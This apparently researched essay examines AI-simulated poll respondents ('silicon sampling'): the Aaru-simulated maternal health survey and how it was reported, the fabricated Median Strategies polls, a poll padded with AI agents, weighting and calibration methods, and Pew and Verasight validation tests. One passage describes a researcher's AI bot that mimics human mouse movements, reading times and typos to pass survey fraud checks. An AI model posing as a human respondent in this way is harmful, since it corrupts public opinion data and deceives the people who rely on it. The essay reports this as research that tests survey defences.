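
Koh's point about lying partly applies here too. People may keep a difficult pregnancy to themselves, in which case a good model could estimate the true rate better than a survey. Heartland Forward could have written that complications have affected an estimated 60% of Americans, and explained where the estimate came from. Saying that people "report" complications is a different claim, because it means they told someone.

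Heartland Forward then reports that more than 86% of respondents who had these experiences support policy action. This would be worth knowing if the respondents were real, since people who have been through complications may have a better idea of what would have helped. But in the simulation, the model supplied both the experiences and the opinions, so the 86% measures only how strongly the model associates the two.

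### How the figures reached readers

Axios' *Olivia Walton*, published on 19 March, is mostly an interview with the investor and philanthropist who founded Heartland Forward's maternal health center. In the only sentence about the survey, Axios reported that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses", and the original version did not indicate that these people were simulated.

The words "their own" are not in Heartland Forward's document, which is about physicians and nurses as messengers on maternal health. Someone may trust the doctor she has seen for ten years and distrust doctors who appear in public campaigns, or the reverse. A persona has no doctor of its own. Axios also quotes a line that is not in the document: "Credibility rests on clinical expertise delivered through state-level channels". The closest match is a heading about "clinical expertise and local channels",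 so Axios may have had a fuller version of the results.

Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation. Its press release of the same day closes by describing a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", and the survey document ends with the note about Aaru. But a reporter in a hurry could easily miss what this meant, because everywhere else Heartland Forward writes of a "poll", "respondents" and "Americans", and even its description of the method refers to "surveying" adults.

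Axios later added an editor's note saying it had updated the story "to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm". The note is undated, but Tangermann's April report places it in March. The updated sentence attributes the findings to Aaru, with that description, but still says they show what "a majority of people" trust, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the firm had interviewed people.

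On 31 March Axios ran another story, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags*, for readers in northwest Arkansas. It gives the 88% as a figure that "the nonprofit says" applies to Americans, and doesn't mention Aaru or simulation. If Tangermann's dating is right, Axios had probably corrected the first story by then. The second story still had no correction in May.

The wording changed at several points on the way from the simulation to the news:

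| Subject | Survey document | Press release | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | 88% of Americans "view" maternal mortality as a serious problem | The same | 88% of Americans "recognize" it as a serious issue |
| Trust | 52.6% trust physicians, 52.1% trust nurses | Health professionals are the only messengers whom majorities trust everywhere | A majority of people trust "their own" doctors and nurses |
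| Medicaid | 75.7% support expanding coverage for postpartum care | More than two-thirds support "Medicaid expansion" | The same as the press release |
| Complications | Nearly 60% of "respondents" | Nearly 60% of "Americans" | Not mentioned |

The change to the Medicaid finding could especially mislead readers in Arkansas. "Medicaid expansion" usually means opening the program to more low-income adults, which Arkansas has already done. But according to the Axios story, it is the only state that has not extended Medicaid coverage after birth from 60 days to a year, and one state legislator hopes to reintroduce a bill in 2027 that would do so. A figure for what "Americans" support could come up in that debate, and readers of the story would have no reason to suspect it came from a simulation.

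Heartland Forward's own pages changed little. In July, its web page introducing the survey, *Maternal Health Poll Key Findings*, still called it "a new national poll" and didn't mention simulation. In August, its online press release (Heartland Forward, 2026) described the research exactly as it had in March.

This supports Weatherby and Recht's warning that simulated findings can be mistaken for poll results. Their further claim that this makes people more distrustful is harder to test here, because nobody seems to have measured how readers reacted to the story or the editor's note.

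### What voters said in July

Four months later the same campaign commissioned a poll of real people. KAConsulting, the firm of the Republican pollster Kellyanne Conway, surveyed 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 16 July 2026. The margin of error was 3 points. According to Axios' *Poll*, 77% said that maternal health in America needs to improve. The figure rose to 86% after the pollsters gave the same voters information that included the death rate and the fact that most of the deaths are preventable. At least 80% supported 13 of the 15 policy proposals in the poll. Femtech Insider's *Poll finds broad bipartisan support for maternal healthcare* reports that a candidate who supported the proposals would appeal more to 79% of these voters.

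A poll of real people isn't necessarily neutral. An advocacy campaign paid for this one, and respondents read facts that strongly support reform. But the 77% came from voters' own answers before they read those facts, and Axios gave the dates, sample and margin of error.

The July poll's 77% and Aaru's 88% come from different questions, so the 11-point gap between them doesn't show how far off the simulation was. The July question was about whether maternal health needs to improve, and Aaru's was about whether maternal mortality is a serious problem. Someone could easily say yes to one and no to the other. The July poll also left out adults who aren't registered to vote, and opinion may have moved between March and July.

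The July poll shows how much a question's context can matter. A few facts moved the result by 9 points among the same people, nearly as much as the gap between the two figures. Heartland Forward doesn't say what Aaru's agents read before they answered. If their instructions included facts about maternal deaths, the 86% might be the better comparison, and the gap would almost disappear.

Matching numbers prove just as little when the questions differ. *60% of US Women Face Barriers to Postpartum, Mental Health Care* (Atta, 2026) reports on a Harris Poll from late March 2026 in which 88% of women said more should be done to make childbirth safer. In July, 88% of voters supported more specialty care and telehealth for high-risk pregnancies in rural or underserved areas. Both figures equal Aaru's 88%, but neither group was asked Aaru's question.

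Checking Aaru's results directly would require asking a random sample of adults the exact same questions at about the same time. Verasight's cheaper panel costs about $4.50 per interview, so asking 1,000 people would cost about $4,500. Outsiders would first need Heartland Forward to publish the questions, and it is now too late to learn what people would have said in March.

Heartland Forward has since commissioned another poll, of likely voters in ten states. The headline result on its *Maternal & Child Health Center for Policy & Practice* page is that 85% want their states to invest more in maternal health. Support was highest in Arkansas, at 91%, though Aaru's simulated respondents there were among the least likely to call the problem extremely serious. Again, the questions are too different for this to count against the simulation. Heartland Forward doesn't name the pollster or describe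 the method on the page, so a reader who remembers the March survey can't be sure from it alone that the voters are real.

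## The fabricated Median Strategies polls, and whether disclosure is enough

In August 2026 an unknown organization called Median Strategies published three American election polls, on Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, the Nevada governor's race and the Los Angeles mayoral runoff in November. It soon admitted that it had made them up. Some accounts get these details wrong, including Traugott's *Reading the 2026 Polls*, which calls the organization Meridian Strategies and refers to a Wisconsin Senate primary and a Los Angeles mayoral primary.

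Weatherby and Recht warned that "pure fictions" were close to passing for political knowledge. Median admitted that its numbers were fictions, so the case is a good test of how far invented figures can spread and how much harm they do, although as far as anyone knows it did not involve silicon sampling.

### What Median published, and who repeated it

The Wisconsin poll put Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist, 23 points ahead of David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive. In Nevada, Median had the Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, leading by 5. The Los Angeles poll, which got the most attention, gave Mayor Karen Bass a lead of nearly 12 points over Nithya Raman, a city council member. According to Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, it also had Bass winning 85% of those who had voted for Spencer Pratt, a Republican, in the primary.

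NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’* describes a three-page document with one sentence on methodology. Median claimed to have surveyed 560 voters between 30 July and 5 August, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in *Mysterious Polling Firm Closes After Releasing Fake Poll Results* (2026). The standard formula gives 4.1 points for 560 people, but anyone can do that calculation, so a correct margin is no evidence that the interviews took place.

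Median released the poll on Thursday 13 August, and the California Post ran a story that evening. CalMatters (2026) reports that several local television and radio stations repeated it too. Bass's campaign shared it on X as evidence that the campaign was "gaining momentum". A spokesman later said that campaign leaders had reviewed the accompanying memo and accepted the poll because several news outlets had reported it. The campaign was treating that coverage as verification, but the outlets evidently hadn't confirmed that anyone was interviewed.

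The organizations that compile polls were more careful. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) report in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* that The New York Times, Real Clear Politics and FiftyPlusOne all left Median out of their databases. Mary Radcliffe, head of research at FiftyPlusOne, had asked Median where it got its list of Wisconsin voters and which company had done some of the interviewing. Median didn't reply. Radcliffe concedes that Median "could have come up with plausible answers" and might then have been included.

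Noah Goldberg, a reporter at the Los Angeles Times, kept asking Median about the poll, and on 17 August Median admitted that the poll was fabricated. In a notice that replaced its website, it called the project a "short-term social experiment". Three days later The Guardian used domain-registration records and a profile on the programming site GitHub to identify the person behind it as Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate. In an interview recounted in Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*, Prakash said that he had worked alone, wanted to see whether fake polls could spread, and had built the website with AI.

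The website is the only part of the affair known to have involved AI. How Prakash arrived at the numbers is unknown; he may have typed in plausible figures or asked a chatbot for them. If he had put a ballot question to 560 AI personas, the result would have been a silicon sample, but nobody could have distinguished it from made-up figures using the three pages that Median released.

Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) treats the hoax as part of an "AI-enabled flood" of fabricated content. That description fits the website, though people could invent poll numbers long before language models. AI reduces the effort needed to make them look respectable. Chris Wilson, a Republican pollster, told Peoples and colleagues that this has "never been easier".

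### What the false numbers changed

A false poll might affect an election by influencing voters directly. The Loop's *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?* lists several possible effects. Some voters may join the apparent winner (the bandwagon effect), and others may rally to the apparent loser (the underdog effect). Voters may also abandon a preferred candidate who seems to have no chance and choose between the leading ones. Because these effects can work in opposite directions, it is hard to predict whom a false poll would help.

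Some experimental evidence suggests the worry is reasonable. In The Conversation (2019), a researcher describes experiments in which biased polls influenced how participants voted, and says political experience was not enough to undo the effect. The researcher adds that it is not yet known whether the same happens in real elections, where voters hear from many other sources.

The Wisconsin primary doesn't show whether Median's poll swayed voters, because we can't separate the poll's effect from that of the genuine polls. Crowley won by half a percentage point, so any help Hong got from Median's poll wasn't enough to win the nomination. Murphy, writing for Urban Milwaukee, notes that more reputable polls had found a lead close to Median's. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), such polls made Hong's nomination seem inevitable.

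So the invented poll was about as accurate as the real ones, which were badly wrong. This is awkward for Weatherby and Recht, who want readers to trust polls because real people answered them. But the real pollsters could go back to their interviews to check whether they had reached too few Crowley supporters, or call the same voters again to find out who had changed their minds. Median had no interviews, and neither would a silicon sample.

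Capitol Weekly's *Gaming the system* says that the poll affected the Los Angeles race, at least in the short term. It affected the news coverage and embarrassed Bass, but nobody has shown that it changed any votes. Median withdrew it after four days, eleven weeks before the runoff. Mark Baldassare, survey director at the Public Policy Institute of California, told CalMatters that the timing was a silver lining, because few people follow politics in August.

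False polls can also affect a race through donors and rival candidates. A donor who believes a candidate is 23 points behind may give to someone else, which makes it harder for the candidate to catch up. Political Wire's *Why Polling Chaos Could Create Big Problems for Politics* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that several Democratic campaigns used unreliable polls in 2026 to attract donors and "scare off rivals", which shows that these campaigns think the tactic works. No donor or candidate is known to have acted on Median's figures.

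A fabricated poll could mislead people who never saw it if it were included in a polling average. Suppose four genuine polls of a mayoral race each show a 2-point lead and a fabricated one shows a 12-point lead. A simple average of the five would show a 4-point lead, twice the lead in the genuine polls. Local races are particularly vulnerable because they have so few polls. In this case, the main averages excluded the fabricated polls, but poll-tracking accounts on social media shared their numbers.

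The best evidence of an immediate effect comes from prediction markets, where people bet on events by trading contracts. A contract on Bass pays $1 if she wins, so a price of 63 cents implies roughly a 63% chance. Peoples and colleagues found that the price on one market, Kalshi, rose from about 63 cents to about 65 within fifteen minutes of Median's post. On Polymarket, about twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in Bass's favor six minutes after the campaign shared the poll. The typical trade that week had been under $10. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls caused no discernible movement.

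With a 2-cent rise, someone who bought 1,000 contracts at 63 cents and sold them at 65 would have made only $20 before fees. Dayen nevertheless argues that there is "literally no other motivation" for planting a fake poll than to game a prediction market. Later evidence doesn't support this. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), a report by the broadcaster NPR, cites two people with knowledge of Prakash's Kalshi trades, who said Kalshi had found no bets by him on these races. A Polymarket employee said Prakash did not appear to have an account there, which is weaker evidence because Polymarket's overseas site lets people trade anonymously.

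Kalshi's spokesman said that its markets had "barely reacted" and called them a filter for misinformation. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and another episode suggests that the markets don't always filter out bad polls. A campaign staffer in the South told NPR (2026) about learning of an unreleased poll that showed the staffer's candidate far ahead. The staffer doubted the poll because it didn't match the campaign's own numbers, but placed bets with colleagues before it came out. The price went up, and "everybody made money". This is one anonymous account, and the poll was dubious rather than invented.

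### Do misleading polls make people distrustful?

Weatherby and Recht also predict that simulated findings will "sow distrust". The most relevant experiments are about a milder problem. In *Misleading Polls in the Media*, Graham, Hillygus and Trexler (2024) studied what they call survey clickbait, news stories that make misleading claims about public opinion. In two US survey experiments, they showed people nonpolitical stories that exaggerated the incompetence of the American public. An example would be a report that a startling share of Americans can't find their own country on a map.

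The stories lowered people's opinion of their fellow citizens' capacity for democratic citizenship. But Graham and colleagues found no evidence that the stories damaged the reputation of the media or the polling industry. They point out that this may give news organizations a perverse incentive, because a bad poll brings in readers without hurting the outlet's reputation.

These results support half of what Weatherby and Recht say about publication. Misleading figures can give people a false picture of one another, but they don't necessarily make people trust polls less. This may be because readers who never discover that a story is misleading have no reason to lose trust. Readers of Median's retraction, or of the editor's note that Axios added to its maternal health story, did find out, so they are more likely to distrust polls. Showing this would take a different experiment, in which participants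 read a poll story and then learn that the respondents were invented.

### Would a label be enough?

No labeling rule would have stopped Prakash, who was lying. Paperwork also offers little protection against a determined fraud. In 2010 the political website Daily Kos said that Research 2000 had supplied it with fraudulent polls. Traugott writes that each poll came with overall results, a methodology section and a sample questionnaire, although Research 2000 had interviewed nobody. The argument about labels is about companies such as Aaru, and clients such as Heartland Forward, that are willing to say what they did.

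Current advice on disclosure assumes that somebody conducted interviews. Traugott, a past president of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters, lists what a pollster should make public:

- a clear description of the method
- who sponsored the research
- the population studied
- how the sample was designed, and its size
- whether and how the pollster weighted the data
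- the mode of interviewing
- the dates of the fieldwork
- the questionnaire

A simulation company could honestly supply almost all of this. It could name its sponsor, print its questions, and describe 2,000 personas that match the census. The descriptions of the method and the mode of interviewing should reveal the simulation, but only if the company explains them plainly. Heartland Forward's phrase, "simulation-based polling methodology", would satisfy a checklist without telling most readers that nobody was asked. A useful rule for silicon samples would require companies to say that nobody was asked, name the model, and disclose the instructions it received and the results of any tests against real people's answers.

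There is a good case that a clear label would then be enough. A headline such as "AI model estimates that 79% of Americans would support paid maternity leave" presents a prediction rather than a report of what the public thinks, so it avoids Weatherby and Recht's central objection. Readers already cope with election forecasts, which also put a number on something nobody has observed. If the harm is deception, an honest description removes it, and readers who think the estimate is worthless can ignore it.

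Some people in polling reject simulated results no matter how they are labeled. Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center says Pew doesn't use AI to say what the public thinks, for both ethical and scientific reasons. FiftyPlusOne had decided by the end of March not to collect "synthetic polls". These are sensible policies for organizations whose job is to report what people say, but they don't show that a labeled estimate from someone else would mislead anyone.

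A better argument against relying on labels is that they get dropped when results are reported. *How survey results are reported in the media* cites a study of the 1997 Canadian election in which newspapers and television rarely mentioned even the sample size. Straight Arrow's *Inside America's political polling problem* describes how a poll released with its full methodology is often cut to two sentences on social media. A badly wrong simulation could also easily produce an extreme result, and Kathleen Searles, a political scientist, told Pacific Standard, in *How Does the Media Choose Which Election Polls to Cover?*, that television news tends to pick polls with such results.

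Readers who do see the label may not give it much weight. *All the Best Polls Agree with Me* (Madson and Hillygus, 2019) reports two experiments, one about the 2016 election candidates and one about a policy issue. In both, how credible people found a poll depended significantly on its results. Neither experiment tested AI labels, but a campaign that likes a simulated figure will probably find reasons to believe it, much as Bass's campaign did with Median's.

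All this counts heavily against a note at the end of a document, but less against a label that is part of the claim. An editor short of space can cut the last five words of "79% of Americans support paid leave, according to a simulated poll", leaving a false report of a survey. In "An AI model predicts that 79% of Americans support paid leave", the label is the subject of the sentence, so removing it means rewriting the claim. Avoiding the words "poll" and "respondents" would help for the same reason. Researchers could easily test whether readers understand the second version better by showing each sentence to a random half of a sample, asking everyone to summarize it for a friend, and counting how many summaries still mention AI.

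## A poll topped up with AI respondents, and the objection that all polls are models

In March 2026 the Public Sentiment Institute, an American pollster, released a poll with 487 respondents, of whom 373 were people who had answered online and 114 were AI agents. Because most of the respondents were people, this poll is a harder case for Weatherby and Recht than the maternal health survey. It also raises the strongest objection to their essay, which is that ordinary pollsters already rely heavily on statistical models, so an AI agent may be just one more model.

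### What the agents added

By the standard formula, a poll of 373 people has a margin of error of about 5.1 points. Counting the 114 AI agents as respondents raises the sample to 487 and lowers the margin to about 4.4, so the poll seems more precise even though no more people were interviewed. Interviewing 114 more people on Verasight's cheaper panel would have cost about $500.

The agents' effect on the poll depends on the gap between their average answer and the true figure for the public. They make up 23% of the sample (114 / 487), so they move the result by 23% of that gap. If 40% of the public approves of the president and 50% of the agents do, the agents raise the poll's figure by 2.3 points. Adding more agents makes this error larger. With 373 agents, as many as the human respondents, the same gap would move the result by 5 points.

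The mixture can still be more accurate than the people alone, because real respondents make up only 77% of it and their chance error counts for less too. If the 373 were a truly random sample and the agents' average had no chance error of its own, the mixture would typically be closer to the truth as long as b was below about 7 points. Adding the agents therefore assumes that they are off by less than that, which might be reasonable for presidential approval and unreasonable for a new question. Readers can't use the 4.4-point margin to check this assumption, because the margin would be the same however wrong the agents were.

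The error probably also differs between groups. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A pollster who is short of Black respondents might add agents to fill the gap. If 40 agents were added to 20 real people, two-thirds of the group's result would come from the model, and a 10-point error among the agents would shift that result by nearly 7 points.

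Even Ben Warner, whose company Electric Twin sells simulated audiences, doesn't consider this kind of topping up particularly defensible. FiftyPlusOne excludes both mixed and fully simulated samples from its averages. One reason is that simulations are likely to share mistakes, since they draw on similar text and assumptions and sometimes the same past polls. Averaging works because pollsters make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Averaging also requires knowing how much information each poll contains, and nobody can determine that for a mixed sample.

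The institute's polls reach the public. Reality Tea's *Kamala Harris Tops JD Vance in Early 2028 Poll* reports the institute's May finding that Harris led Vance by 47% to 38.9% among 893 likely voters. After the March poll, readers have reason to ask how many of those 893 were people.

### How much of an ordinary poll is a model

FiftyPlusOne is G. Elliott Morris's site, but Morris also makes the best case that polls and models are no longer clearly distinct. In *All polls are models now*, in Strength In Numbers, Morris places polls on a spectrum. At one end, pollsters try to draw a sample that already looks like the population. At the other, they take whoever is available, perhaps shoppers at a grocery store, and rely on statistics to make the answers representative. Falling response rates have pushed nearly every pollster toward the modeling end. Morris guesses that polls today are at least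 50% or 60% modeling.

The basic tool is post-stratification. The pollster divides the population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a college degree, finds the average answer among respondents in each cell, and combines the averages:

estimate = Σ (cell's share of the population) × (average answer in the cell)

This is ordinary weighting with finer groups. Argyle and colleagues used essentially the same sum with GPT-3, except that the model supplied the answers within each group. Seen this way, silicon sampling looks like a small step from ordinary weighting.

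Recht notes in *Polls Without People* that, as with simpler weighting, the respondents in each cell have to vote like the people who didn't respond. The ANES, the academic survey that supplied the backstories for GPT-3, didn't meet this condition in 2020. According to Strength In Numbers, it had a response rate of 36.7%, far above that of most polls, but its weighted pre-election estimate put Joe Biden ahead by 11.2 points. He won by 4.5. The ANES team later found that Trump supporters had been less likely to respond, even after adjusting for demographic and geographic factors. Giving some cells more weight can't fix that, because the missing Trump supporters were in the same cells as the Biden supporters who answered.

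This also complicates the early GPT-3 results. Argyle and colleagues compared the model with the ANES, so its Republican share of 47.2% for 2020 counted as a 6-point miss, even though Trump won about 47% of the vote. The match was probably luck, since the model put the Republican share at 39.1% for 2012, when Mitt Romney also won about 47%. Still, a simulation can disagree with a good survey because the survey is wrong.

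Dividing respondents into small groups causes another problem. *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026) weighted 1,000 respondents by combinations of gender, four age groups, four racial groups and four levels of education. That makes 128 cells, with fewer than eight people in each on average. Dividing them again by state would make 6,400 cells, most of them empty. A pollster who wants that much detail has to estimate the empty cells from similar people elsewhere, so the results for those cells are predictions, as they are in a silicon sample.

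Pollsters also have to choose what to weight by, and the choice can matter a great deal. Morris took the polls that Strength In Numbers ran from May to July 2026 and recalculated the generic ballot, the question of which party's candidate people would support for the House of Representatives. Only the assumed mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents changed:

| Party benchmark | Democratic lead |
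|---|---|
| Three-year running average, as published | 7.1 points |
| 2026 figures | 7.9 points |
| Independents who lean toward a party counted with that party | 8.7 points |
| Full five-way breakdown of party loyalty | 9.2 points |

Morris considers all of these defensible. In another test, Morris weighted one pollster's interviews for the Wisconsin primary by the kinds of people who usually vote in August, which cut the error in the margin from about 24 points to about 10. Morris did this after the election, when it was easier to see which weights would have worked, but it shows how much a result can depend on how a pollster weights the same interviews. But Morris also cites a 2018 Pew study in which even the best adjustment removed only about 30% of the original bias.

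Like Pew, some other pollsters widen their margin of error to account for weighting. Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo report a margin of 3.84 points for their 1,000 voters, while the formula for a simple random sample gives 3.1. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults, so the weighted survey is about as informative as a simple random sample of 790. In these polls, modeling increases the stated margin of error, whereas counting AI agents as respondents reduces it.

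Morris is less careful on this point in his own polling. Morris (2026), in *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Monthly U.S. Politics Poll, February 2026 Wave*, gives a margin of error of 2.5 points for 1,566 people. The formula gives that figure when weighting is ignored, but the poll was heavily weighted on nine traits, including party and 2024 vote.

### Correcting a model with real answers

Survey calibration, another technique in Recht's post, combines a model's predictions with a poll. Recht describes it in words. For a simple random sample, the formula is:

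estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of adults support a new tax. A pollster asks 1,000 people about the tax and also has the model predict each person's answer. The model predicts 62% support among these 1,000, but only 55% say they support the tax. The model's prediction for the sample is 7 points too high, so the pollster subtracts 7 points from the 60% and estimates that 53% of adults support the tax. This is lower than the sample's 55% because the sample happened to include slightly too many of the kinds of people who tend to support the tax.

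The correction removes any error that the model makes equally for everyone. If all its predictions were 20 points higher, it would predict 80% for the population and 82% for the sample. The gap would be −27 points, and the estimate would still be 53%.

Silicon sampling uses the model's prediction without the correction. It would report 60% with one model and 80% with the other, and the researcher would have no new answers from people to show that either figure was wrong. Recht remarks that a researcher with complete faith in the model could skip the correction.

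The correction matters most when opinion has changed or when a question is new, since Morris and colleagues point out that the models are weak on new questions. In Marketplace's *Polling response rates are dropping. AI chatbots could be the solution*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier describes a model that gave the traditional conservative, anti-Russian answer to a question about the invasion of Ukraine. Its training data was too old to include many conservatives' shift toward accepting Russia's position. Interviews with a few hundred conservatives would have shown a large gap between the model's predictions and their answers, and the pollster could have corrected for it.

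The Public Sentiment Institute could have used AI in this way by having the model predict the answers of its 373 real respondents and measuring the gaps between predictions and answers, instead of inventing 114 more respondents. A good model would also have justified a smaller margin of error, because after calibration the chance error comes from the gaps rather than the answers. If the model explained half of the variation in people's answers, the margin for a random sample of 373 would fall from 5.1 points to about 3.6, which is lower than the 4.4 points that the agents appeared to provide. If the model explained nothing, the gaps would vary as much as the answers, and the pollster would see that the model hadn't helped.

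But the correction comes only from people who respond, so it can be biased too. Suppose true support for the tax is 57%, so the model's 60% is 3 points too high. If opponents of the tax are more willing to take the survey than supporters of the same age, sex and party, the average gap among respondents might be −7 points instead of −3. The calibrated estimate would then be 53%, which is 4 points too low and less accurate than the model's original prediction.

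So a correction improves the estimate only when its own bias is smaller than the model's error. Statisticians try to reduce the bias by also modeling who responds. A person with a 1% chance of responding, for example, counts five times as much as a person with a 5% chance. They call the combined method "doubly robust" because the estimate has no systematic error if either model is correct. Recht warns that there are no guarantees if both models are wrong.

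Pollsters can at least show how bad the problem might be. Strength In Numbers recommends a measure that Rebecca Andridge, Brady West and their coauthors proposed in 2019. It estimates the true figure under different assumptions about how closely people's willingness to respond is tied to their opinions. West and Andridge have since tested it on 18 pre-election polls.

The objection is therefore right that polls depend heavily on models, and that a poll isn't accurate simply because real people answered it. But polls still differ from silicon samples, because even a heavily weighted poll can pick up a sudden change of opinion. If the president's approval fell by 10 points overnight, both among people who answer surveys and among those who don't, a poll the next day would show the fall, give or take chance error. If the agents' answers stayed the same, a mixture like the Public Sentiment Institute's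 would show a fall of only 7.7 points, and a silicon sample would show none. Morris can therefore consistently say that all polls are models and still keep simulated respondents out of FiftyPlusOne's averages.

### When the human respondents are bogus

Calibration also depends on the human answers being genuine. Many online polls are opt-in, meaning anyone can sign up, often for a small reward. Some people sign up only for the money and click through the questions as fast as they can.

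*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a November 2024 Pew test of 11,114 opt-in respondents. The survey included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker. Nine percent said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of the four.

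Bogus answers add systematic bias as well as random noise. Inattentive respondents, for example, tend to pick whichever answer comes first. On a question about undocumented immigrants, 43% chose "should not be allowed to stay in the country legally" when it was the first answer and 34% when it was the second. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut this 9-point difference to 4.

Removing bogus respondents did not make every result more accurate. Before any screening, the survey had Trump and Harris tied at 48% each, close to the real result. Screening with trap questions produced a 3-point Harris lead, and an automated screening service produced a 6-point one. Mercer's explanation is that the sample had too many genuine Harris supporters, and that this error had been largely offset by bogus respondents, who tended to say they had voted for Trump, possibly because he had won.

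Matching respondents to voter records worked even worse. It put Harris ahead by 7 points and discarded 64% of the sample, including many honest people who didn't want to give their name and address. Only 3% of those who refused answered yes to ten or more of 15 yes-or-no questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Answering yes that often is a strong sign of carelessness.

AI makes it easier to cheat on paid surveys. In Pew Research Center's Q&A, Kennedy imagines someone earning $30,000 a month by running five AI accounts that each complete 200 one-dollar surveys a day. On Pew's own panel, which people can't sign up for, someone using AI to answer could earn about $22 a month.

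Sean Westwood, who teaches government at Dartmouth, built an AI respondent to see whether survey companies could catch one. *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes how it imitated human mouse movements, adjusted its reading time to its persona's education, and made and corrected typos. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses, at five cents each, could have changed which candidate led in each of seven major national polls before the 2024 election. The number is small because those polls were nearly tied.

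Pew's test found probable AI text in only 1% of answers to an open-ended question, but Mercer notes that those were the easy ones to spot. Undetected bots affect a poll in the same way as the Public Sentiment Institute's agents. If bots make up 1% of a sample, they move the result by 0.01b, compared with 0.23b for the institute's 114 agents. The institute knew which of its respondents were artificial and could have left them out.

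These problems don't ruin every opt-in poll. Kennedy says that opt-in polls may give results similar to random samples on questions such as presidential approval among all adults. An analysis by Enns and three colleagues, which Strength In Numbers cites, found that polls using random samples missed the 2024 presidential margin by 3.3 points on average. Other polls missed it by 4.1 points on average, but by only 2.3 when their pollsters met certain transparency standards. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since Pew recruits its panel by random sampling and Enns works for Verasight, which sells some surveys that don't rely on it.

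Opt-in polls are least accurate for rare beliefs and for young people. If 7% of respondents say yes to everything, a belief that 1% of the public holds will appear to have about 8% support. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which 20% of respondents under 30 said they believed the Holocaust was a myth. In a Pew survey that recruited a random sample by mail, 3% of young Americans agreed. Meneses's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making* describes a similar problem in Britain, where a widely publicized 2024 survey that had claimed a rise in church attendance was withdrawn.

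Such failures give good reason to distrust some polls of real people, but they also make simulations harder to test. A model that matched the opt-in poll's 20% on the Holocaust question would look accurate when tested against that poll, but it would overstate the figure in Pew's survey by 17 points.

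## Comparisons with real survey answers by Pew and Verasight

The most direct way to test silicon sampling is to ask a simulation and real people the same questions and compare the answers. Pew Research Center and the survey firm Verasight both published such tests in 2026, and both concluded that simulated respondents are a poor substitute for human ones. Verasight's best simulation came within about 2 points of the real answers on presidential approval but was off by 12.8 points on a question about recent news.

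Both organizations survey real people, so neither is a neutral judge. Verasight sells interviews, and Pew has publicly pledged that "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys", as Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. But a fair test needs good human answers for comparison, and survey organizations are the ones that have them. Morris and colleagues, who ran Verasight's tests, also published their prompt, their question wording and the error on every question, so outsiders can check the test for flaws.

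Academic researchers had already raised doubts in 2024. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee et al. had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt personas with various demographic and political traits and say how they felt about social and political groups. They questioned the quality, reliability and reproducibility of the results. That model is long out of date, so the 2026 tests are better evidence about the method today.

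### Pew's digital twins

Smith and five colleagues at Pew published their study on 30 September 2026. They gave an AI model profile information for each digital twin, had the twins answer survey questions, and checked whether the results matched those of high-quality polls. The study covers topical questions, factual knowledge, how certain the twins' answers sound, and the effect of switching to another AI model. Overall, they concluded that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults.

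One chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

A single flaw could cause both distortions, though they may seem like opposites. Suppose 70% of young people and 40% of old people support a policy, and a model gives every twin the most common answer for its age group. The simulation would show 100% support among the young and none among the old, turning a 30-point gap into a 100-point one. If 75% of the young and 60% of the old support another policy, the same model would show everyone supporting it. The twins in real simulations have many more traits than age, so the effect would be milder but in the same direction.

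Language models do tend to answer this way. In the experiment described earlier, a model always picked the more common of two answers. The same flaw would also explain both problems Courtney Kennedy described in Pew Research Center's interview in May, where she said that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

### Verasight's early experiments

Verasight began with the simplest method. It polled 1,500 American adults in June 2025, then used their demographic and political traits to create synthetic respondents. GPT-4o-mini predicted how each would answer three questions. Two were standard questions about Donald Trump's approval and the generic ballot. The third asked whether to limit local zoning rules to allow more homes, an issue that should have had little coverage in the model's training data.

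The model's estimate of Trump's approval was off by about 4 points, which is tolerable. But it recorded about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him, and its estimates of Black and Hispanic respondents' opinions were off by roughly 15 points on average. On zoning, it put the wrong side ahead, overstated support for both sides, and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, subgroup errors in this experiment averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest subgroups. Some of that error is probably noise in the human poll, since a subgroup of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 points. Noise can't explain the result for Black respondents, though, because a representative sample of 1,500 would include well over a hundred of them.

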